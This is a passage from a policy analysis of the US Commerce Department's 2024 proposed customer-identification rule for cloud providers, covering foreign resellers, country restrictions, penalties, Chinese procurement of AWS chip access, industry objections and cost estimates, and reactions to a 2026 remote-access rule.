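Foreign subsidiaries are a bigger problem. Commerce said in the preamble that a US provider's foreign subsidiary is not itself a US provider. Large American cloud companies sign contracts with many European customers through subsidiaries in countries such as Ireland and Luxembourg. If the rule doesn't cover such a subsidiary, a provider could avoid most of its duties by moving foreign contracts there. If the subsidiary counts as a foreign reseller, the parent would have to certify its program and, in theory, cut it off for running the program badly. Treating subsidiaries as resellers fits the purpose of the rule better, but Commerce would have had to specify in a final rule which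 reading applied.

Providers already do some of this. Microsoft checks the companies that resell its services, in some cases including the identity of one employee. In its main program for cloud resellers, the reseller also creates a record of each customer's company name, address and contact person, so Microsoft usually has the final customer's name. But that name comes from the reseller, and Microsoft's 2023 sanctions settlement partly concerned sales through resellers in which it knew too little about the final buyer.

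### Restricting a country or a person

The proposal would also have let the Secretary of Commerce order providers to refuse or limit certain accounts. An order could cover a named foreign person who had a pattern of using US cloud services for hacking, or of supplying them to hackers. It could also cover everyone in a country, apart from Americans, if a "significant number" of foreign persons there did so, a term the proposal doesn't define.

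Before restricting a country, the Secretary would consider how much hacking comes from it and whether it has a treaty with the United States on sharing evidence. Before restricting a named person, the Secretary would weigh the person's legitimate business and whether a milder step would be enough. In either case, the Secretary would have to consult six other senior officials, including the Secretary of State and the Director of National Intelligence. A restriction would last up to a year, and the Secretary could extend it.

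The power adds fairly little against named people, because the Treasury can already put a foreign hacker on its sanctions list under the same national emergency. The power over whole countries goes further, because it could shut out every small business and journalist in a place that isn't under a general embargo. It could also impose milder conditions, such as requiring an identity document for each new account from that country.

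Some commenters in 2021 said the threat of such restrictions would drive foreign customers to foreign providers, and others doubted the restrictions would work. Both concerns are stronger when the restrictions target a country rather than a person. A company in a country that might be restricted next has a reason to leave its provider early, and a hacker there can pretend to be somewhere else.

Another weakness is the delay before providers must act. According to the preamble, a restriction would take effect 30 days after publication, but under the binding text providers would have 180 days to apply it. In that time, a hacker could change servers many times, or an AI developer could finish a 90-day training run and start another. The Secretary could also use the power only on grounds of hacking, so it would not cover a foreign company that was training a very capable model but not hacking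 anyone.

### Penalties

A provider could be punished even if no hacker ever used its servers. Violations included having no CIP, failing to file a certification, and continuing to deal with a reseller that had no CIP.

The maximum civil penalty for each violation was $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Inflation adjustments had raised the first figure to about $378,000 by 2025. A provider that failed to verify the renter of a five-dollar server would risk a fine many thousands of times the sale price. The maximum for failing to report the $175 million training run in the earlier example would be $350 million. A willful violation was a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

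As Slack and colleagues point out, the government enforces most of its economic sanctions with the same penalties, so sanctions cases give some idea of what providers could expect. Microsoft's 2023 settlement with the Treasury covered 1,339 apparent violations and came to about $2,200 each. Microsoft had reported the apparent violations itself, which lowers the penalty.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that the maximum penalty would push providers to demand documents from every customer, since the proposal didn't specify how much checking was enough. This is plausible for small companies, which couldn't afford a large penalty if their checks fell short. A large provider's lawyers would look at past settlements and worry less. Commerce could have helped both small and large providers by publishing examples of adequate checks for customers renting a small server and for those renting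 a large cluster.

### The Chinese tenders

In August 2024, Reuters reported on more than 50 tender documents from public Chinese databases. According to VOA's *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*, at least 11 Chinese organizations had sought restricted US technology or cloud services over the previous year. Four named AWS as the provider but went through Chinese intermediaries. This broke no US rule, because renting a chip did not count as exporting it.

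The documents are good evidence of what the buyers wanted, since the buyers published them, but weaker evidence of whether the purchases went through. Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, planned to spend 184,000 yuan on AWS services for its language model. A spokesperson said it had not made the purchase, and Reuters could not establish whether it had.

| Buyer | What it sought | Intermediary | Reseller duties under the 2024 proposed rule |
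|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University | AWS servers with Nvidia A100 and H100 chips, for $27,996 | Yunda Technology | Yes, if Yunda held the AWS account |
| Sichuan University | 40 million tokens (units of text) for OpenAI models on Microsoft Azure | Sichuan Province Xuedong Technology | Probably not |
| A Suzhou institute of the University of Science and Technology of China | 500 servers with eight A100s each | Hefei Advanced Computing Center | Only if an American provider supplied the servers |

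At $2.50 per chip-hour, the $27,996 Shenzhen purchase would rent eight H100s for about 58 days, far below any threshold for reporting a training run. The duty to identify customers would still have applied. If Yunda held the account and resold the service, Yunda would have had to verify the university's identity, and AWS would have had to make sure that it did. If Yunda had only arranged an account in the university's name, AWS would have had to verify the university directly.

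In the Sichuan purchase, the university bought answers from finished models. It could not run software of its own choice on the service, so the service was probably not IaaS and Xuedong was probably not a foreign reseller. A check on chip rentals doesn't cover this kind of access.

The Suzhou order was the largest. Its 4,000 A100s have a combined TPP of about 20 million, well above the 12 million limit in the 2026 remote-access rule. The chips would need more than six years to reach 10²⁶ operations, so the order would not have triggered a training report at that threshold. Reuters could not find out who supplied the servers. If the Hefei center used its own chips, there was no American provider to supervise it.

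None of the 2024 duties would have stopped these purchases. The buyers were public institutions that gave their real names, so they would have passed an identity check. The proposal also didn't bar Chinese customers unless the Secretary of Commerce had restricted them. The US government added the University of Science and Technology of China to the Entity List in May 2024, a month after a procurement document recorded the Suzhou award, but that list doesn't generally cover renting cloud computing.

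The chain would have produced a record of who used the servers, but the part identifying Shenzhen University would have stayed with Yunda in China. A 2021 Chinese law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval. AWS could have shown Commerce a copy of Yunda's program, but might not have been able to name any of Yunda's customers. AI oversight would be better served if providers themselves held the names of their resellers' largest customers, though resellers would dislike this.

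A provider also has little commercial reason to look for faults in a reseller that brings in business. Two former Amazon executives told Reuters that the company had sales teams dedicated to Chinese clients. Willful blindness would have counted as knowledge under the proposal, but Commerce would have had to prove it and would have had two employees to do so.

### Verdict

Cloud providers routinely keep customers' billing details, but they keep evidence of identity checks only in some cases. A requirement to keep that evidence for at least two years for every foreign customer would be new. The burden would be modest if providers stored descriptions of documents instead of copies and Commerce shortened the period for login records.

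Certification, government inspection and the count of unverified customers would all be new. The count would be the most useful of the three, because outsiders now have no way to compare providers.

Providers check their resellers selectively, and some collect the names of the resellers' customers. Requiring providers to make every foreign reseller run an identification program, and to drop any that doesn't, would be new. The industry's worry about customer lists is a reason to let resellers file directly with Commerce, but it doesn't justify exempting them. The harder problem is that a reseller's records may be in a country where US investigators can't get them.

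Cloud providers routinely refuse customers on the sanctions list, but the proposed power to restrict every account from a country that is not under an embargo would be new. That power would do little for AI oversight because the proposal tied it to hacking.

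## The industry's case against the 2024 proposed rule

The Commerce Department received 522 comments on the 2024 proposed rule, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024), a law firm's summary. Apart from the privacy and legal objections covered earlier, the big cloud companies and their trade associations made a general argument against the customer identification program (CIP). It has five steps:

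1. Identity checks are easy to evade. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects that a CIP depends on hackers telling the truth about who and where they are.
2. The checks take money and staff away from better defenses. AWS told Commerce this in a comment quoted by Friedman (2024), in *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*.
3. They drive customers to foreign providers. AWS said this too, adding that some customers might go back to running less secure computers of their own.
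4. Watching accounts for signs of abuse works better. CCIA expects more from improving these methods than from a CIP.
5. Abuse deterrence should therefore replace identification. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked Commerce to withdraw the rule, and the Chamber asked it to drop the CIP.

Microsoft accepted only part of this case. It wanted Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" and to target the checks rather than abolish them, according to *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024).

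The Chamber, the coalition and CCIA all signed the CCIA joint letter of April 2024 and rely on the same 2023 report, so the five organizations are not five independent sources.

### The advisers' report

In December 2022, the White House asked the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC) how to keep foreign hackers from abusing American internet infrastructure. The committee's members are executives of companies such as Cisco, Comcast and Lockheed Martin. NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023) concluded that requiring IaaS providers to verify foreign customers' identities was "unlikely to decrease" the abuse and might cause friction with allies.

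NSTAC based this conclusion on briefings, and the briefers disagreed. Some officials expected KYC to make threats easier to monitor. Another official had no data on whether it would be useful and pointed out that hackers change their methods when the rules change. Some people from the financial sector thought even their own KYC was of limited use. NSTAC heard of no rigorous study of the tradeoffs and found no data for comparing banks with cloud companies, so its conclusion rests on the judgment of experienced people.

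They also had an interest in the answer. NSTAC's *Member Conference Call* (2023), the minutes of the meeting that approved the report, shows that Stephen Schmidt of Amazon and Hock Tan of Broadcom led the group that wrote it. Scott Charney of Microsoft chaired the full committee, which approved it unanimously. These people know a lot about how hackers abuse cloud services, but cloud companies' trade associations cite the report as outside support when it came partly from cloud companies. The White House had also asked for recommendations that kept to a voluntary model, so the report was unlikely to propose a new legal duty.

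The finding is narrower than its use in 2024 suggests. It concerns a rule that collects national identification details, but Commerce left national identification numbers out of its proposal. Tan also told the members that KYC requirements "alone" were unlikely to reduce abuse. This weaker claim is easier to accept, since NSTAC says no single measure would be enough. The committee was studying hacking and did not assess whether KYC could help the government find large AI training runs.

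It recommended that government and industry first agree on best practices against abuse, and that Commerce wait for these before requiring providers to collect and keep customer data. Commerce published its proposal four months later.

### How hackers get past identity checks

CCIA lists disguised IP addresses, stolen login details and stolen identities as ways to evade customer checks. Voci adds virtual private networks, internet phone numbers and prepaid cards. Microsoft already refuses internet phone numbers and prepaid cards at sign-up, so those two are mostly a problem at providers with weaker checks.

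A strict identity check would catch some forged passports, but it would not stop a hacker from taking over an account that somebody else opened honestly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a robust criminal market in stolen cloud logins, often for accounts that their owners have stopped using. Some hackers need no cloud account. CCIA cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that took over vulnerable routers, modems and security cameras and used them to hide its attacks.

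The argument that hackers can get around identity checks is strongest for state hackers. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, wrote in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024) that the checks would be a "mere inconvenience" to sophisticated state hackers. It also expects more hackers to use American straw men, who open accounts for them.

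A check can be worth having even if determined people can beat it, because ordinary criminals have to watch their costs. Suppose, using made-up prices, that a fraud gang opens 50 accounts a month and spends $10 on the stolen card and phone number for each. If needing a convincing passport and selfie raised that to $150 per account, its monthly bill would go from $500 to $7,500. This might put a small gang out of business, while an intelligence agency would hardly notice. AI tools that generate faces and documents have probably lowered the real prices since 2024.

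NSTAC warned that KYC rules would increase demand for stolen identities, so more people would have theirs stolen.

NSTAC's better argument is that checking only foreigners encourages hackers to pose as Americans. This is a good reason not to sort customers by nationality, but the industry's fallback proposals would sort them even more crudely. Voci asks Commerce to limit the CIP to customers from countries of concern, or at least to exempt those from allies. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition would let a provider treat anyone who signs up for business services from a US internet address as American. Both proposals would save money, but if hackers can easily pose as Americans, checking only customers who say they are in a country of concern will catch very few of them. This is another reason to choose which customers to check by risk instead of nationality, which neither group proposed.

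### Renting thousands of chips under contract

The stolen-identity argument doesn't work well for a customer who wants, say, 5,000 H100s for 90 days, which costs $27 million at the illustrative price of $2.50 per GPU-hour. The provider signs a contract with a company that has shown it can pay, so a stolen passport is of little use. A stolen account is no better, because the hacker would have to get the provider to raise the account's quota and then spend $300,000 a day without the owner noticing.

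A hacker also needs far less time than an AI developer. Voci cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that in 2023 intruders took an average of 62 minutes to reach other computers on a network after breaking into the first. A hacker can finish before anyone looks at the account, whereas an AI developer has to avoid discovery for three months.

Only the industry's argument about straw-man customers holds up, because a developer could rent through a front company with genuine papers. The front company would still need people who can negotiate with the provider's sales staff and deal with its engineers for months, which gives the provider more to check than a hacker's account would. But Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of hardware while its ownership led to a company registered at an interior designer's address. At this scale the difficulty is finding out who is behind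 the customer, and evidence about stolen passports has little bearing on that.

### What Commerce thought the rule would cost

The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) estimated that the rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because Commerce didn't know how many companies the rule would cover. The lower figure assumes about 25 providers, and the upper one adds all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the Census Bureau's data for 2020.

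The most detailed rival figures come from the Internet Infrastructure Coalition.

| | Commerce, low | Commerce, high | Internet Infrastructure Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | 25 | 1,837 | Possibly more than 17,000 |
| New accounts to check, per company per year | 100 | 1,000 | Far more |
| One identity check | $39 | $39 | $500 to $4,500 at banks |
| Setting up a program | Two weeks of a manager's time | Two weeks of a manager's time | A year of engineering and over $1 million for a smaller company |
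| Checking customers, all companies | $77,880 a year | $71.5 million a year | No total |

Commerce estimated that each check would cost $39 by assuming that it takes an operations manager 20 minutes. The lower estimate of $77,880 would then pay for 2,000 checks a year across the whole industry, which can't be right when the industry includes AWS, Microsoft and Google. The upper estimate would pay for about 1.8 million checks. That is a more believable total, though it rests on the assumption that a small phone reseller opens as many foreign accounts as AWS.

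In the upper estimate, companies would spend slightly more on updating their written programs ($72.8 million) than on checking customers. Commerce also assumed that reporting a large training run would take only 20 minutes. The provider would have had to describe the customer's security practices and four years of thefts, so a few days seems more likely.

The coalition's figure of 17,000 companies is also questionable. It includes every company in the census category for computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting, and many of them probably don't rent out servers where customers can run their own software.

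The bank figures come from a 2022 survey, in which nearly all the banks had between 500 and 3,000 employees working on KYC and most did between 2,000 and 4,000 reviews a month. A bank with 1,500 KYC employees and 3,000 reviews a month would complete only two per employee. The reviews must be mostly of complicated corporate clients, so the figures are little help in estimating the cost of checking someone who rents a five-dollar server. They may be about right for the customer with 5,000 chips, for whom a $4,500 review would add less than 0.02 percent to a $27 million contract.

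The $1 million estimate comes from a single unnamed member of the coalition, but it covers engineering work that Commerce missed. A small web host whose sign-up page was built to take payments would have to hire a verification company, rebuild the page around that company's checks and store the results securely. Commerce allowed for two weeks of a manager's time, which comes to less than $10,000. If just 500 small companies had to spend $1 million each, the one-time cost would be $500 million, nearly three times Commerce's upper estimate for a year.

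Commerce lacked the data to put a dollar value on the rule's benefits, so neither the department nor its critics could show whether the rule would be worth its cost.

### Would it take money from better defenses?

AWS is in a poor position to make this argument. If it had to check a million foreign customers a year at Commerce's figure of $39 each, the cost would be $39 million, or roughly 0.04 percent of its 2023 sales of about $91 billion. AWS could afford that without cutting its security teams, though it might temporarily run short of engineers who know its sign-up system.

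The argument is sound for small companies. If a web host with six engineers assigns two of them to identity checks for a year, it will do less other work, including security.

CCIA argues that the rule could threaten free security services that small businesses and charities rely on. Some providers give away protection against floods of hostile traffic and the certificates that websites use for encryption. A provider that spends $39 checking a customer who pays nothing has no revenue to cover it, so providers might withdraw these services, which would leave many websites easier to attack. Commerce could have prevented this by exempting free security services.

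### Would customers leave?

Small customers might switch to foreign providers. A German web designer who doesn't want to send a passport scan to an American company can move to a European host in an afternoon. Voci adds that several European governments already favor local cloud companies and would use the rule as another reason to do so. NSTAC expected Alibaba and Huawei to gain the most, especially in emerging markets where customers worry less about Chinese data collection.

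The best direct evidence comes from a company that told NSTAC its business suffered significantly in another country after the government there imposed KYC duties on it. The company said customers didn't want to give the extra information. NSTAC doesn't name the company or the country and gives no figures, so the size of the loss is unknown.

NSTAC also says no comparable KYC regime for internet companies exists outside the United States. That was wrong when the committee approved the report in September 2023, because India had issued its directions in April 2022. American providers would lose less business in countries where their local competitors must make similar checks.

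Akin Gump reports that some commenters expected honest AI developers to leave too. That argument is less convincing. A developer that needs 5,000 connected chips has few providers to choose from, and it would be odd to reject one over a form that its lawyers can complete in a morning. The US government also controls exports of the chips, so it can impose duties on foreign data centers that use them, as it did in 2026 for certain customers, and Alibaba and Huawei cannot freely buy them.

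Losing customers to foreign providers would have mixed effects on national security, though AWS counts it as harmful. Some of the departing customers would be hackers. The FBI can get a warrant for records at AWS but may get nothing from an uncooperative host abroad. NSTAC suggests that hackers' move to foreign providers could bring opportunities as well as problems for agencies that spy on foreign networks. The Institute for Security and Technology explains that hackers also rent American servers to make their traffic look domestic. They couldn't do that if they had to use foreign servers.

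### The abuse deterrence program

Commerce's proposal already included a version of the industry's alternative. A provider could apply for an exemption from the identification duties if it had an abuse deterrence program, a set of security practices against misuse of its services. The program would have to suit the provider's size and services and include ways to recognize and respond to warning signs. The Secretary of Commerce would consult other agencies before deciding. An exempt provider would have to keep its program up to date and report significant changes. Several providers could also form a consortium.

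Suppose someone opens an account at noon and by 12:05 is trying passwords on thousands of other companies' computers. The provider's software detects that this is unusual for a new customer and suspends the account at 12:10. A passport check would probably not have stopped the attack any sooner. The industry is right that monitoring works better against this kind of attack, and it also works against American hackers and stolen accounts.

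One purpose of the rule was to give investigators a name to start from, and monitoring doesn't tell the police who opened an account. Industry briefers told NSTAC that KYC had not been shown to help investigations either. A careful hacker would leave a false name, though a careless one might leave a real one. Because monitoring and KYC do different jobs, the success of monitoring is a weak reason to drop KYC. The comments also describe monitoring practices but not how much abuse they catch, so the case for monitoring is no better documented than the case for KYC.

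The industry liked the idea of the exemption but not its terms. CCIA complains that the proposal set no deadline for a decision and let the Secretary revoke an exemption at any time, without notice or appeal. A provider that lost its exemption would immediately be breaking the law, because it would have no CIP. CCIA thinks many companies would avoid this risk by setting up a CIP from the start, which would defeat the purpose of the exemption. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also finds one requirement circular, because the warning signs a program had to cover included suspicious identity evidence, which a provider would have only if it collected identity evidence.

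These are fair complaints, and the Institute for Security and Technology agrees with most of them. The institute would make abuse deterrence the normal route and delay the CIP deadline while a provider makes a good-faith effort to set up a program. Voci goes further, proposing that a provider need no CIP while Commerce considers its application and then have at least two years to set one up, even if Commerce refuses the exemption. If the review took a year, a provider with a hopeless application could put off checking its customers for three years.

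The exemption didn't extend to the reports on AI training runs, probably because Commerce's power to grant exemptions came from Order 13984 and applied to that order's identity checks, while the reports came from Order 14110. The limit also makes practical sense. Abuse monitoring is designed to detect attacks, so even a perfect abuse deterrence program wouldn't flag a foreign company for training a model on rented chips. The claim that monitoring works better therefore applies only to hacking, and gives no reason to drop KYC for large AI customers.

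### Commenters who favored the rule

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, thought the rule would help somewhat but wanted it to be stricter. Its main complaint, in *Comment on the Commerce Department's Proposed Cloud Computing Rules* (2024), was that Commerce would inspect providers' written procedures but seldom check whether providers followed them. It proposed that each provider submit a small random sample of customer cases every year, showing how it had applied its identification or abuse deterrence program.

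This is a good idea and would take little work. If 25 providers sent 20 cases each, Commerce's two compliance employees would have 500 files to read, or about one each per working day over a year. The files would also provide some of the evidence both sides lacked. The group also wanted providers to report foreign customers whose rented computing could make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A provider would find that hard to judge, for the same reasons it can't judge a model's hacking abilities.

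The Motion Picture Association supported a wide rule, presumably because film studios want to know who runs piracy websites. According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, the association argued in 2022 that the definition of IaaS should include content delivery networks, domain registration, online advertising and payment processors. The studios' interest gives some support to the coalition's fear that a rule aimed at foreign hackers would spread to much of the internet.

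### Strong practices and heavy burdens

Some companies told Commerce that they already had measures against misuse and that further safeguards would be an undue burden. These claims are consistent because the existing measures mostly differ from the proposed duties. The practices in the CCIA joint letter include analyzing customers' behavior for risk and responding quickly to incidents. A company can do both well without verifying customers' identities, recording owners or certifying a program every year, so these duties would be extra work.

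The letter also mentions "account creation requirements", but a provider can't take credit for its existing checks and also count them as a new cost. The more it already checks at sign-up, the less the rule would add. Commerce used this reasoning in its low estimate, which assumes that many companies already collect similar information and that some have already set up a CIP.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition says providers have no means of monitoring what customers run, but it also praises automated systems that compare an account's usage with its past behavior. Such a system would detect 30,000 chips running day and night.

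### Microsoft in 2023 and 2024

In its May 2023 blueprint, Microsoft endorsed KYC for companies that supply computing to developers of highly capable AI. In April 2024 it asked the Commerce Department for narrower duties than the department had proposed. These positions are consistent, because a company can want checks on developers of powerful models and still object to checking a hobbyist who rents one small server.

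The committee vote of September 2023 also fits this. Four months after the blueprint, Charney moved to approve the report that called KYC unlikely to reduce abuse. If his motion reflected Microsoft's view, the company thought KYC was useful for overseeing AI but doubted it would stop hackers. The evidence roughly supports that position.

This position is also convenient for Microsoft. Narrower duties would cost it less, and endorsing the blueprint committed it to very little because the blueprint didn't define a powerful model. A better test of Microsoft's commitment would be whether it supports a rule with a definite threshold that some of its largest customers exceed.

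### Reactions to the 2026 remote-access rule

The 2026 remote-access rule meets some of the industry's 2024 requests. The Chamber wanted checks limited to countries of concern, the joint letter proposed the same limit for AI reports, and Microsoft wanted targeted duties. The new rule is mostly limited by country and amount of computing, but it also requires a license, which the government can refuse.

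Early reactions have come mostly from lawyers and the trade press. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, expected significantly more scrutiny of chip sales to data centers abroad. Morrison Foerster told clients that people had generally anticipated some of the changes but not others, and that the rule has major implications for many industries. That is partly because it also covers the design and manufacture of advanced chips. Law firms have a reason to stress how complicated a new rule is, but this one leaves basic questions open.

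In 2024 companies could object before they had any duties, but this time the rule took effect first. The comment period ends on January 19, 2027, which leaves the bureau 29 days to read the comments and change the rule before existing data centers need their licenses. Operators that find the rule unclear can't safely wait for the bureau to clarify it.

The industry will find several of its 2024 arguments harder to use. Checking costs little for customers who rent 760 chips or more. Monitoring for abuse can't replace the checks, because the rule restricts who gets the computing, however well they behave. A Chinese-owned customer can't avoid the rule by moving from an American provider to a Malaysian one, because it applies to the chips anywhere outside the United States.

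The competition argument still applies in a different form. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it is committed to promoting American technology worldwide for legitimate commercial purposes. A Chinese-owned company that can't rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia may rent Huawei chips instead, which would give data centers that want its business a reason to buy Huawei's chips. How often this happens will depend on how good Huawei's chips are and how many it can make.
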